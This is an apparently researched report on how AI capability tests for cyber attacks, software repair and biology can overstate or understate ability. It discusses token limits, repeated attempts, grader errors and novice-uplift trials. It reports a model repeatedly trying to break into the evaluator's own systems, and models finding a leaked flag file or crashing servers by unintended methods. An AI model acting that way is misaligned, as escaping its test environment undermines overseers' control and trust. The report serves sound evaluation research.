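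One of the bugs is in PHP, a programming language for websites. A function that builds a list of values crashed when its two endpoints had certain combinations of different types. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting all endpoints of different types. It would still pass PHP's older tests, but it would break a feature that people use, because PHP is supposed to accept some of those combinations. The maintainers' new test includes one that PHP should accept, so the patch would fail.

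| Model | Stops the crash | Passes the maintainers' tests | Share of failing patches that the crash check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 75% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, estimates b for the crash check, taking the maintainers' tests as the truth. For Opus 4.7, the check accepted 33 of the 44 patches that failed those tests. The apparent rise from 60% to 75% could be chance, because there were so few failures per model. Le and colleagues warn that crash checks exaggerate progress, but in their own figures the crash rate rose by 12.5 points between the oldest and newest models, while the stricter rate rose by 17. The crash check did exaggerate how often the models succeeded, which left little room for further improvement to show up in the score.

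The maintainers' tests are also imperfect, because they can be incomplete or reject a sound patch that departs from the maintainers' design. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added different checks and found a similar gap. It tested each patched program on many related crashing inputs, then compared the program's behaviour on harmless inputs with that of a carefully checked fix. The top three agents passed over 97% of tasks when only the original crash was tested, 75% to 82% when the related crashing inputs were added, and about half when behaviour on harmless inputs was also checked. Across 11 agents, the single-crash check inflated scores by a factor of 1.83 on average. That factor is probably too large for ordinary bugs, because the benchmark deliberately uses flaws whose cause lies away from the place where the program crashes, and an agent that patches only the crash site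 will usually get those wrong.

Their study also found possible contamination. On an older benchmark, 25% of the agents' patches closely resembled the fix that developers had published years before. Some of these could be coincidence, as there are only so many ways to add a missing limit check. Better tests can catch a shallow patch but not a memorised one, because the copied fix works. Shen and colleagues therefore moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code, so that a remembered patch would no longer fit unchanged.

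### A real attacker would take shortcuts too

A crash check is a poor test of software repair, a defensive skill, because the aim is to remove the flaw, not just to stop the crash. But an attacker who wants to take down a server may not care which flaw crashes it. Criminals also search the web, reuse other people's work and take the easiest way in, so evaluators who disallow any departure from the intended solution may make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute left internet access on in its cyber tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

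The objection is right about some shortcuts and wrong about others, and evaluators can sort most of them by asking whether the same route would exist outside the test. CAISI applies much the same standard when it defines contamination as access to information beyond what the realistic setting would offer. The answer depends on what real situation a task represents, so evaluators should write that down before they see the results.

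Whether finding a published solution demonstrates a relevant ability depends on what the task represents. Cybench tasks have public write-ups because they come from competitions, but a company's private network has no public guide to breaking into it, so a model that finds a write-up has shown nothing about its chances against such a network. If the task instead represents attacking a system whose owner has not fixed a well-known flaw, instructions for exploiting the flaw may well be public, and a model that can find and apply them has an ability that a real attacker could use.

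Whether an agent deserves credit for using an existing solution can also depend on when that solution became available. One agent in the study by Le and colleagues searched a project's history, found the fix for an earlier bug of the same kind and followed it almost line for line. They classify this as leakage, though they accept that a human developer would have done the same. The earlier fix was available to anyone who had to repair the bug at the time, so the agent deserves credit. Another agent downloaded the later fix for the bug it was working on, which nobody could have done when the bug was new. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a case similar to the first, from a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Any mathematician could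 have used that preprint, so the solution is legitimate, even if it demonstrates less originality than the author had hoped to test.

It is harder to judge whether a model deserves credit when it exploits a real but unintended vulnerability. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server, and some tasks are checked by whether the server stops responding. In 4.8% of the logs, models took the server down by a general method unrelated to the flaw. This doesn't show that they could exploit the flaw, but it may show that they could take a server offline, which is harmful in itself, if the same method would work on a real target. It might not, because many commercial websites have defences against being overwhelmed with traffic, and a lone test server may have none.

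A leaked answer file is usually the easiest case to judge. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach. Real targets don't contain the evaluator's answer, so the pass should not count. If the file had been part of the simulated target and held a password that an administrator forgot to remove, the pass should count, because real networks contain such passwords and attackers look for them. The two cases can look almost identical in a transcript, so a reviewer has to know which files belong to the target and which to the test.

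A model that reaches the answer without using the ability being tested may still show a different ability. AISI describes a task that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to break into the institute's own evaluation systems, but failed because they were well secured. If it had broken in and obtained the flag, the flag would not have been evidence that it could do the original task. The break-in would still have been serious evidence of hacking ability, and evaluators would have needed to report it separately.

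## How much ability do limits on tokens, attempts and feedback hide?

A model gets no credit for a task that it would have finished just after the budget ran out. The 20-reading limit in the yeast task gives the same failing result to a model that needs 30 readings and one that would still fail with 200. Looser limits can overstate ability, because a model that can keep guessing, and learns each time whether it was right, may pass without an ability that would help anyone outside the test.

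### Several attempts at one task

Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model can fail a task and then pass it on the next attempt. Developers allow for this by reporting pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts will all fail 35% of the time, so its pass@10 is 65%. A tester who sees ten failures in a row therefore can't rule out a 10% success rate, and at that rate someone who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

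Testers don't know p, so they run n attempts at a task and count the c that succeed. They then work out how often a random choice of k of those attempts would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, which gives the estimate

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds. Of the 252 ways to pick five attempts, 126 leave out the successful one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting c/n = 10% into the first formula would give 41%. This shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

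The estimate for a whole test is the average over its tasks, and here the independence assumption can be misleading. A model might have a 10% chance of solving every task on one test, while on a second test it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. With a single attempt per task, it would score 10% on both. With ten attempts, it would score about 65% on the first but still 10% on the second, because extra attempts only help on tasks the model failed by chance.

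On hard programming problems, real models have behaved more like the second case. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) analysed results from a competitive programming benchmark on which most of the older models had ten attempts per problem. Models released before September 2024 solved 3.8% of the hard problems per attempt and 7.0% within ten attempts. The formula above would give 32% for ten attempts. A simulation with independent attempts gave 19.6%, which was presumably lower because the simulation let the success rate vary between models and problems, but was still almost three times the true figure. Newer models solved 27.6% of the hard problems in a single attempt, far more than the older models solved in ten.

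Luck seems to play a larger part in hacking tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission tested two unnamed models on Intercode, a set of 79 capture-the-flag tasks. On 57% of the tasks, one model passed some attempts and failed others, and the other model did so on 49%. A developer therefore can't calculate pass@10 from a single-attempt score and has to run the ten attempts.

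### What does one success cost?

With independent attempts, the expected number needed for one success is 1/p. So

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

At $2 per attempt and a 10% success rate, a success costs $20 on average. That figure applies to an attacker who will accept breaking into any of a thousand companies, because the average already includes failures on the well-defended ones. An attacker who wants one particular network may face a task that the model never solves, however much the attacker spends.

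In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench tasks, which come from past hacking competitions. They capped the cost of each run and did not tell the models about the cap.

| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Runs refused | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | None | $1.45 |
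| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | None | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |

Raising the cap for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, added 10 points to its success rate. The average cost per solved task rose by only 42 cents, but each additional solve cost about $4.60 (the extra spending divided by the extra solves). That is a steep increase but still a trivial sum for an attacker, so the lower cap would have hidden an ability that almost anyone could afford.

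Cost per success can also mislead when reported alone. GPT-5.6 Sol looks the cheapest at hacking in the table because it refused nine runs in ten almost immediately, at almost no cost.

### The AI Security Institute's budget study

The most thorough study of these limits is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. It used up to 100 tasks from each of five general benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' rubrics) and Humanity's Last Exam, without its multiple-choice questions. It also reused AISI's earlier results for 71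 capture-the-flag tasks and for a cyber range called The Last Ones, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

The researchers loosened several limits at once. They gave each run 5 to 30 million tokens on the general benchmarks, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and up to 100 million on the range. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run on the general benchmarks passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced its earlier steps with a summary the model had written. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one.

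Each model made five runs at every general task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the model was told only that its answer had been saved after each submission. In the other, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In every cyber run, the model was told when it had succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
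|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

Adding the gain from a larger token budget to the gain from resubmitting would count some successes twice, because a model needs tokens to try again. On HealthBench, the two gains are also measured on different scales. The larger budget raised the average rubric score by 0.3 points, while resubmitting raised the share of runs that scored above the midpoint by 14.2 percentage points.

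The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are unsurprising, because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's budget, by contrast, grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, perhaps because a model either knows the relevant medicine or doesn't. The gains on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath had a spread almost as large as their average, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

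The same token limit can also hide more ability as models improve. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, and Kendall's tau between a model's release date and that gain was 0.94. It was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Developers have a good reason to keep the same limit from year to year, since it makes scores comparable, but on tasks where newer models gain more from extra tokens, a limit that hid little of what last year's model could do may hide much more of what this year's can.

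Several short attempts are often a poor substitute for a single long one. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for one long run across ten short ones, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse. A developer that reports pass@10 with a tight token limit has therefore reduced the effect of bad luck but may still have stopped every run too early.

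Readers often can't tell which limits applied. Of the 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks that the study examined, 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many answers the model could submit.

### Cyber tests at 50 and 100 million tokens

All ten models that AISI had tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. A model counted as improving if its success rate was rising by at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs on each of 71 tasks, two successes between 25 and 50 million tokens would have been enough to meet this lenient threshold. So the limit was still cutting off some successes for every model, but this result doesn't show how many.

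The evidence from cyber ranges is stronger. In The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database on a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios* that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's ranges by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take a model from ten steps to about sixteen. In the later AISI study, three of the five models were still improving on The Last Ones at the largest budget. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview near the top.

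Some of AISI's best-known figures are based on much tighter token limits. In February 2026, it estimated that leading models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of the budget in the capture-the-flag runs. If newer models make better use of large budgets, the trend may be steeper without that limit.

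Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was next, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled.

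*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. But a range that a model always solves hides ability, as a token limit does, because it can't show how much harder a network the model could break into. A count of complete solutions also hides partial progress, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at the first step or just short of the last.

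### When a bigger budget doesn't help

A very tight limit can reverse a ranking. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a paper from the security company Alias Robotics, split 40 Cybench tasks into 171 subtasks and allowed one attempt of five steps at each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2%, while Mistral Large 4 solved 54.4% and the company's own largest model solved 56.1%. In the cost study, the older Claude Opus 4.8 had solved 76.2% of whole Cybench tasks under much looser limits. The tests are not the same, and refusals may have lowered Opus 5.5's score, but five steps leave a model little chance to explore before acting.

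Models that run out of tokens don't necessarily need more of them. In the joint testing exercise, one of the two models, Model E, hit the token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. Seah and colleagues found that both models' gains had already become small before they reached 1 million tokens.

The transcripts suggest why. In 29% of its runs, Model E issued exactly the same command at least three times in a row. The other model did so in 12% of its runs and usually gave up long before the limit. Some tasks may also have been broken. An automated reading of the Intercode transcripts flagged failed internet access, which more tokens wouldn't fix, in nearly all of about 40 hard tasks.

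These models were weaker than today's, with average success rates of only about 8% and 10% on Cybench, so the result is a poor guide to what a stronger model would do with 5 million tokens. It does show that a run can hit the limit without the limit being the cause of its failure. A better check is to plot successes against tokens used. If most successes come early and the curve is flat well before the limit, raising the limit moderately probably won't help that model with that set-up.

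A flat curve can be misleading, because something other than the token limit may be stopping the runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, AISI's models used up their 5 million tokens in only 2% of the runs without feedback. The other 98% ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A different prompt, or software that pushed the model to try a new approach, might have made better use of the same budget.

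The effect of a limit also depends on the kind of task. Kassianik and colleagues also gave models a defensive task, investigating simulated attacks by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap on these investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. They concluded that success depended less on the amount of reasoning than on choosing the right searches.

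### Guessing with help from the answer key

Loosening a limit can create false acceptances as well as reveal ability that was already there. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. The published gains and ratios imply that the models got about 24% right on their first submission, about 33% after resubmitting without feedback, and just under 50% after resubmitting with it. Each time the grader marks an answer wrong, the model can rule out that answer and keep looking. A user who didn't know the answer couldn't give the model that feedback.

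On SWE-Bench Pro, the two conditions differed less, at 16.0 points against 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a run ever succeeded. The effect was probably smaller in programming partly because the model can run its code and check whether it works.

The figures without feedback are also somewhat high, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model then replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro. Best-of-many scoring has this problem in general, because it uses the answer key to pick out the right answer, and a user would have to do that without the key. In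 a small pilot, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks, so part of the selection can be automated.

Repeated submissions also multiply a grader's mistakes. If the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability b, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of N wrong answers is

1 − (1 − b)ᴺ

If a grader wrongly passes 2% of bad answers, the chance that it passes at least one is 18% over ten wrong submissions and 64% over fifty. The AISI study checked for this problem on Humanity's Last Exam by having two stronger models regrade a sample. The original grader had passed 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, which would add at most about half a percentage point to the score over ten tries. It had also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, so its errors mostly lowered the scores.

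That check could not catch mistakes in the key, because the stronger graders used the same key. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam suggest that at least 15% of its stored answers are wrong. On those questions, a model that gives the true answer is told it is wrong and tries again, and it is marked correct only when it gives the key's wrong answer. Some of the 25.2 points may come from matching wrong answers in the key, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

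How much a model can gain by guessing depends on how many answers are possible. With four listed options and feedback after each submission, a model that knows nothing has a 75% chance of being right by its third submission and is certain to be right by its fourth. This is why McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions. Allowing three tries at a hacking flag helps a guessing model far less, because it has almost no chance of guessing a long secret string. More runs do, however, give a model more chances to cheat.

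### Exploits and experiments

Correctness feedback belongs in a test when the real task also supplies it. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic for tasks where something outside the model can check the work, such as by running code or checking a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

Exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws, are close to the ideal case for repeated attempts, because an attacker can run each one and see whether it opens a way into the system. With a private copy of the software, the attacker can do this thousands of times without anyone noticing. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is therefore a fair measure of the danger here, and a test that allows one attempt without feedback will understate it.

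Feedback is especially valuable in long attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and the model gets each one right 97% of the time. If every step has to work the first time, the whole attack succeeds only 38% of the time. If the model can tell when a step has failed and retry it once, with an independent 97% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 97% of the time. Retries help less on a live network, where a failed step may crash a server or alert defenders.

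A failed biology experiment provides much less information. Cells that die may have been contaminated, too warm or short of a nutrient, and the dead culture looks much the same in each case. The model's suggestion may also have been right, but the person carried it out badly. The person can describe the failure to the model and ask again, but each round requires another experiment, which uses up materials and can take days or weeks to produce a result.

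The cost formula shows how much this matters. Let c be the cost of getting one answer from the model and v the cost of finding out whether it works. Then

expected cost per success = (c + v)/p

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 10% of the time and each answer costs $1. If checking an exploit costs almost nothing, finding one that works costs about $10 on average. If checking a laboratory suggestion takes $500 and a week, finding one that works takes about $5,000 and ten weeks. Nearly all the laboratory cost comes from checking, so a higher success rate would reduce it far more than cheaper answers would. For most laboratory troubleshooting, the score on the first answer, or the first few, is therefore closer to what a user would gain than the best of fifty.

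It makes more sense to choose the number of attempts and the feedback for each task than for a whole field, because tasks within each field differ. In biology, the student with the cloudy yeast broth can dilute a sample and read it again within a minute, and design software can screen thousands of proteins before anyone makes one. In cyber, an attacker may have only one chance to trick a particular employee.

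Test designers can also attach a penalty to feedback instead of simply allowing or forbidding it. In the investigation exercise that Kassianik and colleagues used, the model receives a hint after each wrong answer, and each hint reduces the points it can still earn. A biology test could similarly give the model the result of a simulated experiment after each failed suggestion and deduct the time the experiment would take from the model's time limit.

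### Once or every time?

Pass@k counts a single success in k attempts as a pass, but some uses require the model to be right every time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ, which falls as k grows while pass@k rises. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this consistency with 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%, which is about the chance of getting five independent tries all right at 97% each.

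The difference is much larger on tasks nearer the limit of a model's ability. One of the models in the joint testing exercise solved Intercode tasks 56.5% of the time on average, and on 57% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. If it solved those tasks half the time, it solved about 85% of all the tasks at least once but only 28% every time.

The 85% better describes an attacker who can see at once which attempt has worked. The 28% matters more for someone who can't check the model's work, such as a novice following a long protocol in which a single wrong step ruins the batch. OpenAI's rule for its cyber range, one success in 16 runs, fits the attacker's situation. AISI's 80% standard for its cyber trend better fits someone who has to rely on the result, and it will show a dangerous ability later than a test that requires only one success.

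## Do fixed test questions predict what a person can do with the model?

A novice who works with an AI model has to decide what to ask, judge which answers to trust and do the work by hand. Most dangerous-capability tests leave all of this out. The model receives one finished question, usually written by an expert, and a grader marks the reply.

### What a single question leaves out

In the yeast question, the writer already notes that the broth looks thicker each time while the readings stay flat. A real student might mention only the readings, and the model might then reasonably blame a lack of sugar. But the student could also do things the test doesn't allow, such as asking what "dilute" means, coming back an hour later to say the fix didn't work, or asking a second model to see whether the answers agree. The student could also get correct advice and then measure the water wrongly.

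A test score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the student will achieve. Suppose a model scores 50% on questions like this one. The student gives it all the necessary details 60% of the time and carries out good advice correctly 70% of the time. If the model is never right without the details, one round of advice solves 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of the student's problems. Four independent rounds solve 1 − 0.79⁴ = 61%. Four rounds are realistic for cloudy broth, but less so for an experiment that takes weeks to show that it has failed.

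How much a model helps also depends on what the person could have done without it. If the student would have solved half of these problems with a search engine, even 61% means the model added only 11 points. A fixed test has no control group of people working without the model, so a model can score well on questions anyone could look up.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared how biology novices did with and without models on tasks from eight sets of tests. Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English or psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, either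 with models or without them.

People in the control condition could search the web but could not use AI models or the AI summaries that search engines now display. In the other condition, people could use as many models as they liked, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Only one task, a long virology design problem, allowed sessions of up to 13 hours. Most of the multiple-choice questions had a 90-minute limit.

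Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on SecureBio's virology test and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the assisted novices with experts, who could search the web but not use models, and with models working alone.

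| Test | Experts | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | 22.2% | 27.7% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The comparison favours the novices, who had 90 minutes per question while the experts had only 15 to 30. Time can't be the whole explanation, since novices without models also had 90 minutes and did far worse, but experts might have made better use of an extra hour. The question format also helped the novices, because an expert had already picked out the relevant facts and put them in the right technical terms. A novice could paste the question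 into a model without understanding it. The result shows that novices can get expert-level answers to questions that experts have written, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so for problems they have to describe themselves.

On the molecular biology test, novices with access to models scored about half as much as a good model alone, though they could have roughly matched it by copying its answers. They must often have rejected a right answer or chosen a wrong one. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On these tests, people using models scored lower than the models alone, even though the format spared them the work of writing the question.

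On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, the novices outscored the models working alone, perhaps because the novices had up to four hours, the web and several models, while each model alone answered in one go. But the result rests on only 18 questions, and a score of 27.8% would be five right answers. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found some of its questions online.

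On the long virology problem, models gave no measurable help. Novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Both groups had received the published paper describing the central method, so the control group already had the most useful thing a model could have found. Models appeared to help much more on a coding task that involved splitting DNA sequences, where the average score was 16.7% without them and 77.8% with them. Only about 15 people did that task, so each average comes from a few people.

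These novices may also have been better than average at using models, since some had experience in testing them or writing prompts. Even so, when those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer loses only a point on a test, but someone who trusts it in a laboratory can spend weeks on a plan that was never going to succeed.

### Novices in a laboratory

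In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to do molecular biology by themselves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies involved ten or fewer people or covered only short tasks. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), in which employees new to laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide.

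Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the web, and 76 to use the web alone. Everyone received goals but no protocols, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests.

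The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had to practise pipetting and measure an amount of RNA.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on any individual task either. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The group with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

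The main result is a very uncertain measure of how much the models helped. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

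The trial is more informative about how often novices succeeded with models. Four of 77 did, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13%. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% with models and 12% without. They clearly overestimated assisted novices, though the trial can't show whether the models helped a little or not at all. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, similarly concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

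Test scores had suggested a larger effect. One of the trial's organisers notes in a commentary published by METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models based on the models' results on ProtocolQA, SecureBio's virology test and a set of questions about cloning, the kind of DNA assembly that the plasmid task required.

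### What the transcripts showed

One explanation for the low completion rates was that novices lack tacit knowledge, and the cloning results seemed to support it. Before assembling the plasmids, participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 produced both plasmids. It looked as if the models had helped nearly everyone plan the work, but most people had then failed to carry it out in the lab.

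In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. They found that many of the 56 participants had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. They then used participants' notebooks to identify the fragments and assembly method each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
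|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in the last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable assembly method | 29 |
| Produced both plasmids | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding put the success rate at 12 of 56, or 21%. It falsely accepted some plans, as automatic graders do with some answers, because it checked that the right fragments were on the order form but not that the person knew which ones to use.

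In the transcripts, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including about which fragments and method to use. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently got sequences and reagents wrong. They noticed too that people with models asked for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better.

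### Which explanation fits best?

In the reanalysis, planning errors stopped 31 of the 60 people who requested materials, and 17 of the other 29 failed for some other reason. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those 29 (41%), about 25 would have made the plasmids instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench. Wrong plans therefore prevented many successes, but most people would still have failed with better plans.

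Missing hands-on skill probably explains many of those remaining failures, though bad advice about the bench work may have caused some. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure teaches things a written answer doesn't. But this barrier was lower than many people assume. More than half of the novices without models kept human cells growing through three rounds of transfer to fresh dishes, which requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in SecureBio's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. The trial somewhat supports their argument for cell culture, but much less for the full sequence of tasks, which about 94% of participants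 didn't finish.

Poor questions from users are harder to separate from poor answers. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped with troubleshooting. But neither heavier use nor more image uploads predicted success at cell culture. This is weak evidence that better use wouldn't have helped, because people who are stuck are likely to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. A bad question can also lead to a wrong answer. If a novice leaves out the DNA sequences and the model guesses instead of asking for them, both have contributed to the mistake. That may be why a model's ability to handle bad prompts matters so much when novices use it, and why a test that uses only carefully written prompts can't measure that ability.

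The tests also seem to have left out some of the decisions the work depended on. A multiple-choice question about cloning states the decision and lists the options. In the trial, the novice had to realise there was a decision to make, find the sequences and then describe the goal.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a newer test than the similarly named LAB-Bench, comes closer to this. It gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next step. The instructions didn't say which records mattered. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced biologist might give such a hint without noticing, but a novice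 usually couldn't. The scores may be somewhat too low, because the criteria reward only the experiment the laboratory chose.

Tidy data can also make a test unrealistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the charts and images in existing benchmarks often come from published papers and may lack the ambiguity of everyday results.

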